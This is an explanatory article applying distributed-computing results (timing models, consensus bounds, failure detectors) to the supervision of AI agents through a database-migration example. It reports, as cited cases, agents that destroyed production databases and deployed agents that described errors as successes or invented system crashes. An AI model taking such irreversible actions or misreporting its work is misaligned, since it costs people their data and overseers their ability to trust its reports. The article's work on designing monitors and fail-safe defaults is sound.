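# Partial synchrony and fail-safe defaults for AI agents whose messages arrive late or not at all

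## What a supervisor can learn from silence

Distributed computing is the branch of computer science that studies programs that run on separate machines and cooperate by sending each other messages. Since the 1980s, its researchers have worked on what a program should do when an expected message does not arrive. The sender may have broken down, it may be slow, or the network may have lost the message, and the waiting program cannot directly check which of these happened.

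The same problem now comes up in the supervision of AI agents. An agent here is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can change files and run commands as well as answer questions. A supervisor is the program or person that watches the agent and can hold, stop or permit its actions. The supervisor expects the agent to send results, requests and heartbeats over a channel, usually a network. A heartbeat is a short message sent at regular intervals to show that the agent is still running. The supervisor also has a timeout, the length of silence after which it stops waiting and does something else.

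Suppose an agent is moving a company's records from an old database to a new one. Every 30 seconds it sends a heartbeat with a line on its progress. At some point it must delete the old copy, and nobody can undo the deletion because the company has no backup. At minute 12 the agent reports that it is still copying. The next two reports do not arrive.

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes a coding agent that wiped a company's data in nine seconds, well under the time between two heartbeats.

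### Four explanations for the same silence

When an agent's reports stop arriving, the agent may have crashed. It may be slow because of a long query or a long chain of reasoning. The network may have dropped the reports. Or the supervisor may have been paused because its machine was overloaded or its operating system gave the processor to another program, and the reports have arrived but are still unread.

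People tend to forget the last of these, and to underrate the third when several reports go missing together. In *The Timed Asynchronous Distributed System Model*, Cristian and Fetzer (1999) measured both on a cluster of workstations. Under heavy load, the network and operating systems dropped about 2.9% of three million messages. If the losses had been independent, two in a row would have been a one-in-a-thousand event, but one process missed 53 in a row. The usual cause was buffer overflow on the receiving side, where the operating system could not hand over messages fast enough, so a slow supervisor can lose reports that reached its machine. When six processes were observed for a day, the typical disturbance was one slow process. The hardware is obsolete and the percentages will not carry over, but bursts of loss are a good reason not to count three missing heartbeats as three separate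 pieces of evidence.

Here is the position a minute after the last report:

| What happened | What the agent is doing | The old copy | What the supervisor has observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent crashed | Nothing | As the crash left it | A report at minute 12, then nothing |
| The agent is slow | Still working towards the deletion | Present for now | A report at minute 12, then nothing |
| The network dropped the reports | Working normally | Present or already gone | A report at minute 12, then nothing |
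| The supervisor was paused | Working normally | Present or already gone | A report at minute 12, then nothing |

The right response differs from row to row. A crashed agent needs a restart, but restarting a job whose agent is merely slow puts two agents to work on the same records. The supervisor can't tell from the last column which response is right.

Chandy and Misra's *How Processes Learn* (1986) turns this observation into a definition. Two runs of a system are isomorphic with respect to a process if that process goes through the same sequence of events in both. The process knows a fact in a given run exactly when the fact holds in every run isomorphic to that one with respect to the process. In the table, the agent has crashed in the first row but not in the second, and the supervisor's events are the same in both. The supervisor therefore knows neither that the agent has crashed nor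 that it is alive.

They also proved that a process can learn a fact about another process's internal state only by receiving a message. A crashed process sends no messages, so in their model, which has no clocks, no process ever learns that another has crashed. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had made the same point in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) about a system whose network never loses messages. Without clocks or limits on delay, one process cannot tell whether another has died or is only running very slowly.

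A clock can help the supervisor rule out rows of the table. If the supervisor knew that the agent never pauses for more than ten seconds, a minute of silence would rule out the second row. This inference depends on whether such limits exist and whether anyone knows them. The timing models of distributed computing make different assumptions about both.

The supervisor can send the agent a message asking whether it is there. A reply would show that the agent was running when it replied, but a lack of reply would have the same four possible explanations as the original silence. It is also worth querying the old database directly, because an answer would show whether the copy still existed at that moment, though a slow agent may delete it a second later.

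In Cristian and Fetzer's model, a process that misses an "I-am-alive" message can still conclude that either the sender or the message has failed, provided the process was itself running to receive it. They note that this is enough for many purposes, because the waiting process only needs to know whether it can reach the other one in time. A group choosing a leader, for example, can back a candidate that answers. That information is not enough for the supervisor of the database job, which needs to know whether an agent it cannot reach is about to delete something.

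### A late report and a late verdict

People often confuse waiting for a silent agent with waiting for a reviewer, a person or model that must return a verdict before a proposed action may run. Suppose the agent finishes copying and asks for approval before deleting the old copy, but the reviewer does not answer. The reviewer may be at lunch or may never have received the request. The agent cannot tell which, just as a supervisor cannot tell why an agent is silent.

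A rule that suits a late verdict can be wrong for a late report, because different things can happen during the wait. While the verdict is late, the deletion cannot start, so the old copy is safe and waiting only delays the migration. While the agent's report is late, the agent still holds its permissions and may be using them, so the database may be lost while the supervisor waits.

A late verdict can also cause late reports. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) mentions that LangGraph, a software framework for building agents, has a function that pauses an agent to request human approval. If the agent sends no heartbeats while it is paused, a supervisor who never saw the request will mistake the silence for a fault in the agent.

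### Kinds of fault

Engineers sort faults by how badly a component may misbehave. Lamport and Lynch's survey *Distributed Computing* (1989) gives the usual scheme, with slightly different names.

The mildest fault is a crash fault, in which the process stops and does nothing more. In fail-stop, the easiest version to handle, the other processes know that it has stopped. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales contrast this with fail-silent, in which they do not know. The database supervisor has to deal with the fail-silent version. In an omission fault, the process keeps running but fails to send or receive some messages. In a timing fault, the response comes outside the interval that the specification allows. An arbitrary fault, also called Byzantine after a story about generals with traitors among them, can involve any behaviour, including false reports, and does not require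 malice.

Each kind of failure includes the milder ones as special cases. A crash is the omission of every message after some moment, and an omission is a message with infinite delay. Lamport and Lynch see little use in distinguishing late messages from lost ones, since algorithms with clocks usually discard the late ones. That shortcut is harder to accept for an agent, because a report that the old copy is gone matters just as much when it arrives three minutes late.

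Lamport and Lynch considered crash faults adequate for designs that need modest reliability, but thought it necessary to assume Byzantine faults, in which a component can behave arbitrarily, where a failure could threaten lives. Byzantine faults are already a practical concern for AI agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, cites a study of one production system in which the model described errors as plausible successes. It also cites a study that found that deployed agents under impossible constraints made up external problems and even system crashes, and that giving them accurate information mid-session did not correct this. A supervisor of such an agent has to doubt even the reports that arrive.

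### Safety, liveness and actions nobody can undo

The supervisor wants the migration to have two kinds of properties, safety and liveness, which Lamport and Lynch define. A safety property is a guarantee that something bad never happens, for example that the agent never deletes the old copy before the new one is complete. Any run that violates it does so within a finite number of steps. A liveness property is a guarantee that something good eventually happens, for example that the migration finishes. However long a run has gone on, it can still continue in a way that satisfies the property.

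No finite wait can refute the claim that an agent's report will arrive eventually, because that is a liveness property. The claim that the report will arrive within 60 seconds is a safety property, which 61 seconds of silence refutes. Setting a timeout replaces the first requirement with the second. The supervisor can then use silence as evidence, but a healthy agent that is slow will also violate the requirement.

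A supervisor that stops the agent at every doubt can protect the old copy but never finish the migration. Groups of agents seem prone to similar stalling even without an overcautious supervisor. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) describes tests in which groups of up to 16 language-model agents had to settle on a number. The groups that failed mostly reached no agreement at all, and rarely agreed on a corrupted value. The tests used small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

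How much harm a safety violation does depends on whether anyone can repair the result. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) offers the simplest test. It calls an action reversible if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot, and irreversible otherwise. A database change is reversible while its transaction can still be rolled back, but sending an email is irreversible. Zhai and colleagues add an intermediate class of compensable actions, such as booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee. They classify deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible.

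A backup may not restore everything, though. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. The backups saved only part of the data.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the party restoring it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. In the paper's experiments, restoring a whole file from a snapshot after a colleague had edited it erased the colleague's edit every time. Dropping a table that an agent had created also erased a row that someone had added since, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before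 the agent acted. A supervisor who waits through an agent's silence may therefore lose the chance to undo its action cleanly. An undo that would have been clean at minute 12 may destroy an afternoon's entries if the supervisor waits until evening.

The labels are also open to dispute. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's proposed ratings, and agreed with the pair's draft register on 75 of them. Most of the disagreements went towards the more cautious class.

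### Why researchers treat agents as distributed systems

An agent and a supervisor on separate machines form a small distributed system. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, March 2026) argues that the description also fits whole teams of agents, because they share four properties with distributed systems. Each agent works from its own local context and cannot see the state of the whole. Agents coordinate by sending messages, and they work at the same time. They also fail, by stalling, hallucinating or returning wrong results, where an ordinary machine would crash or fall out of sync.

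The group tested the idea on teams of one to five agents with twenty programming subtasks. Agents that chose their own subtasks overwrote each other's files and started on functions whose prerequisites did not exist yet. Their teams had a median of 19 failed tests, against 4 for teams with subtasks assigned in advance. But under fixed assignment, one slow agent held up the rest. The slowest agent typically finished 2.64 seconds behind the others' average, against 1.42 seconds where agents could pick up whatever work was left. Distributed-systems theory predicts both patterns, so the results are fair support for the comparison. However, the experiments did not include crashes or lost messages, and the group leaves tolerance of such faults to future work.

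*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research that injected faults into the messages between agents across 29,000 executions. Of the resulting failures, 21% produced no immediate signal. Under message faults, teams with a flat structure completed 53% of their tasks, while teams arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3% because they had no alternative path for the information.

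Nobody in this literature claims that classical models fit AI agents perfectly. Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that agents write to each other in natural language, which is open to interpretation, and that their failures are semantic and probabilistic, whereas classical models assume well-defined failures. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) add that an agent may answer the same input differently each time, and that the meaning of messages can drift over many exchanges without an obvious error at any step.

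This randomness limits which results from distributed computing apply to agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* applies to them the theorem of Fischer and colleagues that no protocol can guarantee agreement in a system without time limits if even one process may crash. The proof assumes deterministic processes, so the theorem as stated does not cover an agent that samples its outputs. Fischer and colleagues had already suggested a way around the theorem, which is to require agreement only with probability 1.

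The argument about silence holds despite all of these objections, because it depends only on what the supervisor has and has not received. Whether a missing report would have been in a fixed format or in loose English makes no difference. The comparison with distributed systems fails when reports do arrive. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) observes that a machine in a distributed system is typically either up or down, while an agent's reasoning can get gradually worse without the agent crashing. Such an agent could send its heartbeat on time every 30 seconds while copying the wrong records.

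## Three assumptions about time: synchronous, asynchronous and partially synchronous

Two limits determine whether the supervisor can infer anything from a minute of silence. The delay bound, Δ, is the longest time a message can take to arrive. The processing bound, Φ, limits how much machines can differ in speed. Every working process takes at least one step in any Φ consecutive ticks of an outside clock. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defines both bounds. The three timing models differ in whether these bounds exist and whether anyone knows them.

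### Known bounds

In a synchronous system, both bounds always hold and the designer knows them. Suppose messages take at most two seconds and, under the processing bound, the agent sends each heartbeat at most three seconds late. If a heartbeat is due every 30 seconds, at most 35 seconds can pass between two arrivals. After 36 seconds without a heartbeat, the supervisor can conclude that the agent has crashed, because a slow agent, a lost report or a paused supervisor would each break one of the bounds. The supervisor still can't tell whether the agent deleted the old copy between its last heartbeat and the crash.

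Few real systems can guarantee this much. Cristian and Fetzer point out that a synchronous system needs a limit on how often failures occur, so that spare time and equipment can mask them. They consider such a limit unreasonable for almost all distributed systems. Wrongly assuming synchrony also has serious consequences. If one heartbeat takes 40 seconds, the supervisor wrongly registers a crash and may restart a job that is still running.

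### No bounds at all

An asynchronous system has neither bound. Messages arrive eventually, but one could take a year, so the supervisor can't conclude from silence, however long, that the agent has crashed.

That ignorance affects any group of processes that must agree on one decision, such as whether to delete the old copy. Researchers call this problem consensus. Every working process must decide, no two may decide differently, and the decision must depend in some way on what the processes started with. Fischer and colleagues proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one process may crash.

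The proof relies on undecided states, in which both decisions are still possible. The system can leave such a state only when some process takes a particular step, and the proof shows that bad timing can always prevent that step from determining the decision.

1. Some starting state is undecided. Line up the possible starting votes from "all keep" to "all delete", changing one process's vote at a time. Somewhere along the line the outcome switches between two neighbours that differ only in the vote of one process, p. If p is silent from the start, the others cannot tell the neighbours apart and must decide the same in both. At least one of the neighbours therefore allowed both outcomes.
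2. From an undecided state, the network can always deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the state undecided. Otherwise there would be a moment at which the next step of a single process p fixed the outcome, one way or the other. But p might crash at that moment, so the others must be able to decide without it. If p was only slow, it then wakes up and takes a step that can still fix the opposite outcome, which contradicts the decision already made.
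3. Repeating the second step forever gives a run in which every message arrives and nobody decides.

No process crashes in that endless run. The possibility of a crash is enough to cause it, because the other processes must be ready to go on without p. Fischer and colleagues concluded that every asynchronous protocol for committing a database transaction has a "window of vulnerability", in which one delayed process can keep all the others waiting indefinitely. They also found that the living processes always reach a decision if they are a majority and no process dies after the protocol starts.

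Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer (1987) proved in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* that consensus remains impossible when message delay has no limit, even if all processes run in lockstep. Their intuition is that a protocol fails when a crash can hide the deciding event from the other processes, and unlimited delay can keep that event hidden for as long as necessary. If message delay is bounded but processing time is not, consensus is possible only if a process can receive a message and broadcast its response in one indivisible step. An agent that reasons for minutes between reading a message and answering it does not meet that condition.

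### Bounds that are unknown, or hold only later

Dwork and colleagues defined two models between these extremes. In the first, the bounds always hold, but nobody knows their values. In the second, the values are known, but the bounds hold only from some unknown moment on, called the global stabilization time (GST). A system that fits either model is partially synchronous.

"Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony" describes the two versions of partial synchrony as games between a protocol designer and an adversary. When the bound on message delay, Δ, is unknown, the designer supplies the protocol first and the adversary then picks Δ. In the version with a global stabilization time (GST), the adversary picks Δ first, the designer writes a protocol for that Δ, and the adversary then chooses when Δ starts to hold, without any signal to the protocol that it has.

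Dwork and colleagues reject picking a value for Δ and calling any process faulty if its messages take longer. If the value is too small, every process may soon count as faulty, and the definition of consensus sets no requirements for faulty processes. The protocol would then meet its specification even if healthy machines disagreed. In the migration, a supervisor could keep a promise never to run two healthy agents at once by declaring the slow one unhealthy, but both agents would still be writing to the same records.

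Dwork and colleagues point out that the delay bound need hold only until the protocol finishes, so the network doesn't have to stay reliable forever. Their protocol for crashes, with N processes in lockstep, finishes within 4(N + 1)(N + Δ) steps after GST. For three processes and a delay bound Δ of ten steps, the bound must hold for at most 208 steps after GST, and the network may then deteriorate again.

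*Motivating global stabilization*, a 2021 article by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that an asynchronous network may delay infinitely many messages, each for a finite time, while the GST assumption allows it to delay only finitely many. Since the adversary can stop delaying messages at any moment, a protocol that is correct under this assumption must be able to recover from every state that delays can produce.

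The supervisor gains less from this than one might hope:

| Model | Bounds | What long silence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Always hold, known | The agent has crashed |
| Asynchronous | None | Nothing |
| Partially synchronous, unknown bounds | Always hold, unknown | The agent has crashed, or the bounds are longer than the supervisor allowed for |
| Partially synchronous, GST | Known, hold from an unknown moment | The agent has crashed, or GST has not come yet |

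In the last two rows the supervisor can be wrong about a healthy agent any finite number of times.

The GST version usually fits real networks better, according to *Flavours of partial synchrony* (2019), a post on the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts. Internet delays probably stay below a second 99% of the time, but nobody can give a useful limit during an attack or an outage. A designer who assumes GST can set Δ for normal conditions and rely on the protocol to stay safe when delays are longer. Assuming an unknown but permanent bound instead means letting the estimate grow towards the worst delay that will ever occur.

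In theory the choice matters less. A protocol that works for every unknown bound also works with GST, because a run that stabilizes at time T looks like a run whose delay bound was T + Δ all along. Constantinescu, Ghinea and colleagues (2024), in *Brief Announcement*, proved the converse with a clock that gradually slows down, showing √t when the true time is t. Suppose messages take up to nine units. A message sent at time 16 arrives by time 25, while the slowed clock moves only from 4 to 5. From then on every message appears to arrive within one unit, so a protocol built for a bound of one unit works. The proof covers only "time-agnostic" properties, which depend on the order of events and not on measured time.

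Designers should also ask what happens to messages sent before GST. *Partial Synchrony variants* (Abraham, Efron and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three possibilities: the old messages all arrive by GST + Δ, they arrive eventually with no limit on the delay, or the network may lose them. Simplex, a consensus protocol, needs certificates from earlier rounds. Without resending them, Simplex works if they all arrive by GST + Δ but can stall forever if the network may have lost them. Tendermint, another consensus protocol, avoids this problem by resending the information it needs in each round.

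An agent that reports a deletion once and then exits makes the same mistake as a version of Simplex that doesn't resend messages. If the network loses that report, the supervisor may never learn of the deletion, however well the network works afterwards. Dwork and colleagues showed that when messages can be lost before GST, any consensus protocol that tolerates a crash has some run in which a working process must keep sending messages forever. They add that in practice it is enough to resend a message until it gets through.

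A single system may also need more than one timing model. *Granular Synchrony* (Giridharan, Abraham and colleagues, 2024) treats a network as a mixture of synchronous, partially synchronous and asynchronous links. A supervisor might reasonably assume a known delay to a database in the same rack, but not to an agent that depends on a model hosted elsewhere.

### Why safety cannot rest on timing

Partial synchrony might seem to let a designer use timeouts to keep the old copy safe, since the timeouts will be right in the end. Dwork and colleagues give a short argument against this:

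1. Suppose a protocol is correct whenever the delay bound holds from some moment T on, whatever T is.
2. Suppose that it nevertheless violates a safety property in a completely asynchronous run. The violation happens at some finite moment, say minute 14.
3. Nothing that happened up to minute 14 prevents the network from becoming timely at minute 15. There is therefore a run with the same first 14 minutes in which the bound holds from minute 15 on.
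4. That run contains the violation, yet it is one of the runs in which the protocol was supposed to be correct. This contradicts the first premise.

A protocol that is correct for every T stays safe even if the network never becomes timely. This guarantee does not extend to liveness, because a migration that has not finished by minute 14 can still finish later. A design should therefore let timing affect when work progresses, but never whether harm is possible.

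An agent could follow one of two rules for deleting the old copy. Under the first, it deletes the copy if nobody objects within ten minutes. If the network delays an objection by eleven minutes, the data is lost even if the network works perfectly afterwards. Under the second, the agent deletes the copy only after it receives confirmation that the new one is complete. A slow network can delay this deletion for days, but it cannot make the agent delete the copy wrongly.

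Developers can weaken the first premise by accident. Trail of Bits warns that they may think they are assuming only GST when they are also assuming something about when it will arrive. A team that relies on every outage ending within an hour has made this extra assumption, and the argument no longer holds for a two-hour outage.

### A requirement that mentions time

Suppose an agent controls a vehicle that must brake within five seconds of the supervisor's command to stop. This is a safety property, since a vehicle still moving at second six has permanently violated it. The second and third steps of the argument apply here, but the first premise fails. If the network becomes timely only at second six, the command may still be in transit when the five seconds end, so no protocol that waits for the command can be correct for every T. The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish safety for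 any such protocol.

The time-agnostic properties of Constantinescu and colleagues reflect the same distinction. A protocol can guarantee "never delete the old copy before checking the new one" through any delay, because the rule concerns only the order of two events. Delay alone can violate "brake within five seconds", because that rule sets a time limit.

The designer can sometimes meet the requirement without relying on a message to arrive. The vehicle moves only while it holds a recent permission, and brakes by itself when the permission runs out. A lost message then makes the vehicle stop, and braking depends only on the vehicle's own clock and brakes, which engineers can test. Because these must still work on time to prevent harm, the design rule holds only for the timing of messages. The change also helps only in tasks where stopping is harmless.

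### How many processes agreement needs

Dwork and colleagues worked out how large a group must be to guarantee consensus when up to t of its members fail:

| Fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or omission | Any size | 2t + 1 | Impossible |
| Arbitrary, with signed messages | Any size | 3t + 1 | Impossible |
| Arbitrary, without signatures | 3t + 1 | 3t + 1 | Impossible |

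Their protocol for crashes shows where 2t + 1 comes from. The processes take turns proposing a value. A proposer may put a value forward only if at least N − t processes find it acceptable, and it decides only after t + 1 processes confirm that they have locked the value, meaning they will accept no other for now. A rival value would later need N − t supporters. Since N − t and t + 1 add up to N + 1, which is more than the number of processes, at least one of those supporters would have to be locked on the first value. Two different decisions are therefore impossible, and the argument doesn't depend on clocks.

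Timing affects only whether the protocol finishes. The proposer can count on hearing from N − t processes and needs t + 1 confirmations, so N must be at least 2t + 1. With arbitrary faults, up to t of the confirmations may be false. The protocol therefore requires 2t + 1 confirmations, so that at least t + 1 come from non-faulty processes, and N must be at least 3t + 1.

Signatures remove the limit on how many faulty members a synchronous system can tolerate, but they don't raise that limit in a partially synchronous system. A partially synchronous team of agents that signs its messages still needs at least four members to tolerate one that behaves arbitrarily.

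Even a large enough group agrees only if its members follow the protocol. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents that often met the size requirement, N at least 3B + 1 for B misbehaving agents, and could still fail to agree. The formulas guarantee that a suitable protocol exists, but not that a model prompted to cooperate will carry it out, which is a good reason to run the protocol in ordinary code around the model.

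### One supervisor and one agent

A partially synchronous group needs at least three processes to tolerate one crash, but a supervisor and an agent make only two. The proof that two are too few is short enough to work through here, using the database as the example.

Suppose the supervisor and the agent must agree on whether to keep or delete the old copy. If both initially prefer the same option, they must choose it.

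- Both prefer to keep the copy, but the agent crashed before the start. The supervisor must eventually decide alone, say after one hour. It has to choose "keep", because the agent might be alive, with the same preference and slow messages.
- Both prefer to delete it, but the supervisor crashed before the start. By the same reasoning the agent decides alone on "delete", say after two hours.
- The supervisor prefers to keep the copy and the agent prefers to delete it. Both are running, but every message between them takes three hours. The supervisor has received exactly what it received in the first case, so after one hour it decides to keep the copy. The agent has received what it received in the second, so after two hours it deletes it.

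Longer timeouts do not help, because the delays can be even longer. The theorem also holds when clocks are perfectly synchronized.

The two sides therefore cannot rely on reaching a joint decision, and each needs a default that is safe whatever the other is doing. The agent can safely default to deleting nothing until an approval arrives. The supervisor can assume that a silent agent may still be running, and so start no replacement on the same records. If either side crashes, or the network fails between them, both copies survive, though the migration may not finish.

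Changing one default can undo this. If the agent deletes the copy after an hour without an answer, the data is safe only when the supervisor would have approved. If the supervisor restarts the job after an hour, the records are safe only when the first agent has stopped. In both cases one side is guessing about the other and can't check its guess from silence alone.

Adding a third process, a witness on another machine, lets the group tolerate one crash. Any decision then needs confirmation from two of the three, so an agent that has lost contact with both of the others can no longer decide on a deletion by itself.

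### Clocks without a delay bound

Under Cristian and Fetzer's timed asynchronous model, two processes can get something short of agreement, which is often enough. The model allows messages to arrive late or never and processes to crash or run slowly, with no limit on how often any of this happens. It also assumes that every machine has a clock that drifts from real time by no more than a known rate. The workstation clocks that Cristian and Fetzer measured drifted by at most a few hundred microseconds per second.

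In theory, the GST model requires the system to become timely and stay so, but Cristian and Fetzer's core model does not. Its protocols guarantee results only while the system is stable. For example, if a majority stays in timely contact for a known length of time, it will have a leader by the end of that time. Designers who need a guarantee that work will finish can add a progress assumption, that stable periods of some minimum length keep returning. Cristian and Fetzer consider this reasonable for local networks, but not necessarily for wide-area ones that can split for hours or days.

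They also choose a timeout for messages. As the design rule requires, a poor choice can make the service fail more often or respond more slowly, but it cannot make their protocols incorrect.

Clocks let a process learn something without receiving a message. Suppose one process allows another to lead for ten seconds. After ten seconds, plus an allowance for message delay and clock drift, the first process knows that the second's term is over, even if it doesn't know whether the second has crashed. Chandy and Misra showed that only a message can bring such knowledge, but their model had no clocks. Cristian and Fetzer argue that without clocks, their version of leader election becomes impossible again, even if the network loses no messages and at most one process can crash.

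*PADRE* (Essamé, Arlat and Powell, 1999) applies the model to driverless trains. A controller for each section of track keeps a list of the trains in it and tells each train how far it may go. For reliability, the controller has two units, a primary and a secondary that takes over if the primary fails. But if a message about an arriving train reaches only the primary, which then fails, the secondary takes over with that train missing from its list and may let the next train run into it.

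The two units cannot solve this by agreeing on every message, since two parties cannot guarantee agreement over a network that may lose messages. PADRE gives them different roles:

1. The primary regularly sends the secondary a message that amounts to "stay on duty". If none arrives for a time I, the secondary puts itself in quarantine, where it can neither control trains nor take over.
2. The primary forwards each incoming message to the secondary and waits for an acknowledgement before acting on it.
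3. If no acknowledgement comes, the primary stops sending "stay on duty", waits for a time Q, and then acts alone.

Q must be long enough that the secondary is out of action by the time it ends, whatever happened to the messages. If the secondary discards any message that took longer than Δ, and clocks drift by at most a rate ρ, then Q must be at least Δ(1 + ρ) + I(1 + 2ρ). With Δ at one second, I at five seconds and a generous drift of 1%, the minimum is 6.11 seconds. Δ is only a cut-off for accepting messages, and messages may take longer than that to arrive. The secondary can enforce the cut-off by timing the round trip on its own clock, because a reply cannot have taken longer than the round trip.

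Quarantine reduces availability. If the primary fails while the secondary is in quarantine, neither unit controls the section, and a train that gets no new target stops at its old one. Essamé and colleagues also used a two-position hardware relay to ensure that there is never more than one primary. They noted that doing this in software would require a third unit to form a majority.

PADRE depends on units that never send false messages and that shut down when they cannot keep to their own limits. A prompt instruction to stop after a minute of silence does not make an AI agent such a unit. The timer has to run in software that the agent cannot override.

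In the same line of work, *Fail-Awareness in Timed Asynchronous Systems*, by Fetzer and Cristian (1996), adds an indicator to a service so that its clients always know whether it is meeting its normal timing guarantees. A supervisor with such an indicator could show "no timely contact with the agent since minute 12", whereas many dashboards would keep showing the last reported status.

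## Suspecting a failure and knowing of one

When a timeout expires, the supervisor has reason to suspect a crash, but it may be wrong. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) worked out how much a program can achieve with such suspicions. They gave each process a failure detector, a component that keeps a list of the processes it suspects have crashed. The detector may add a healthy process by mistake and remove it later, and two processes' lists may differ at the same moment.

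Chandra and Toueg defined failure detectors by how good the lists must be and left open how a program produces them, so a programmer can prove an algorithm correct without mentioning timeouts. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for how AI agents report their state, cites failure detectors as the formal version of heartbeat monitoring.

### Completeness and accuracy

Suppose the supervisor of the database migration never suspects the agent. It makes no false accusations, but if the agent crashes at minute 12, the supervisor waits forever and the migration never finishes. Now suppose the supervisor suspects the agent from the first second and never changes its mind. It misses no crash, but its suspicion gives no information about whether the agent has crashed. Larrea, Fernández and Arévalo (2004) use both extremes in *On the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors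 in Partially Synchronous Systems* to show that a detector needs guarantees of both completeness, which limits the crashes it misses, and accuracy, which limits its false suspicions.

Chandra and Toueg distinguish two grades of completeness and four of accuracy. A healthy process here is one that never crashes.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong completeness | Eventually, every healthy process permanently suspects every crashed one |
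| Weak completeness | Eventually, for every crashed process, at least one healthy process permanently suspects it |
| Strong accuracy | No process suspects another before it crashes |
| Weak accuracy | There is some healthy process that nobody ever suspects |
| Eventual strong accuracy | From some moment on, no healthy process suspects another healthy one |
| Eventual weak accuracy | From some moment on, there is some healthy process that no healthy process suspects |

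The grades of completeness are interchangeable. If the processes regularly send each other their lists of suspects, each recipient can add the names it receives and remove the sender, which was evidently alive. If one process permanently suspects a crashed process, all the others then come to suspect it permanently too. Chandra and Toueg proved that this exchange preserves all four grades of accuracy.

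The detectors therefore differ mainly in accuracy. A perfect detector has strong completeness and strong accuracy. An eventually perfect detector has strong completeness but only eventual strong accuracy, so it may suspect healthy processes for a while but must eventually stop. An eventually strong detector has strong completeness and eventual weak accuracy, so in a group of five healthy agents that monitor each other, it may go on suspecting four of them, on and off, forever.

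All of these definitions concern crashes. As *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out, they do not cover an agent that keeps running but does its work badly.

### A timeout that grows with each mistake

Chandra and Toueg give a simple algorithm for an eventually perfect detector, based on an idea from Dwork and colleagues. With one supervisor and one agent, it works like this:

1. The agent sends a heartbeat at regular intervals.
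2. The supervisor starts with some timeout, say 60 seconds. If no heartbeat arrives for that long, it puts the agent on its list of suspects.
3. If a heartbeat arrives from an agent on the list, the supervisor takes the agent off and lengthens the timeout, say by ten seconds.

The algorithm works under a weaker assumption than either of Dwork and colleagues' models. The bounds on message delay and processor speed have unknown values and hold only after an unknown global stabilization time (GST). The network may lose messages before then.

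Suppose that after GST the longest gap between two heartbeats is 95 seconds. Timeouts of 60, 70, 80 and 90 seconds can each lead to one false suspicion. After the fourth false suspicion, the timeout is 100 seconds, and the supervisor never wrongly suspects the agent again.

The first half of the general proof covers an agent that crashes and so sends no more heartbeats. After the last heartbeat in transit arrives, the timeout expires and the supervisor suspects the agent. Only another heartbeat could reverse that, so the suspicion is permanent.

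Suppose the agent is healthy but the supervisor suspects it infinitely often. Between any two suspicions, a heartbeat must arrive to take the agent off the list, and each time the timeout grows by ten seconds, so it eventually exceeds any limit. But after GST there is a longest possible gap between heartbeats, and once the timeout exceeds that gap, the supervisor cannot suspect the agent again, which contradicts the assumption. The supervisor therefore makes only finitely many mistakes, and a heartbeat corrects the last of them.

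The argument fails in an asynchronous system, because the gaps between heartbeats can grow as fast as the timeout does. Even where the proof holds, the algorithm can become slow to detect crashes, because the timeout never shrinks. A hundred false suspicions during one bad night would leave it at 1,060 seconds, and the supervisor would then take almost 18 minutes to notice a real crash.

### Nobody can tell which mistake is the last

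The supervisor makes only finitely many mistakes, but it can't know when it has made the last one, because it gets no signal when GST comes. Even after a month without a mistake, it may make one tomorrow if a delay is longer than any before it. Chandra and Toueg note that a process cannot determine at any given time whether another process is healthy, or whether that process will escape suspicion from then on.

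Larrea and colleagues proved that no cleverer algorithm can fix this under partial synchrony, even if at most one process ever crashes. Their proof compares two runs:

- The agent crashes at the start. Since the detector is complete, the supervisor must suspect it at some point, say at minute 20.
- The agent is healthy, but none of its messages arrive before minute 21. Up to minute 20 the supervisor has received exactly what it received in the other run, namely nothing, so it suspects the agent at minute 20 here too.

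Both of Dwork and colleagues' models allow a 20-minute delay, because the unknown bound on message delay may be longer than that or the global stabilization time (GST) may come later. A perfect failure detector is therefore impossible.

A group can reach agreement under partial synchrony as long as a majority of its members are healthy. Larrea and colleagues conclude that perfect failure detection is harder than agreement. A group can decide what to do about a silent member without ever finding out whether that member is alive.

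The word "eventually" also leaves open how fast a detector notices crashes and how often it is wrong in the meantime. Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which $\Diamond \mathcal{P}$ Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (the symbol stands for "eventually perfect"), measured both for 13 detectors on a network of real machines. They replayed the same recorded heartbeats to most of the detectors and ran the rest, which send their own probes or cooperate, live. No detector was best in every case. When detection could take up to half a second, a detector called 2W was best in 12 of 16 combinations of operating conditions and accuracy measure. With stricter limits, the choice depended much more on the conditions. The designer of a supervisor should therefore be wary of a detector that has outperformed only one other, on a different network.

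### Asking other machines

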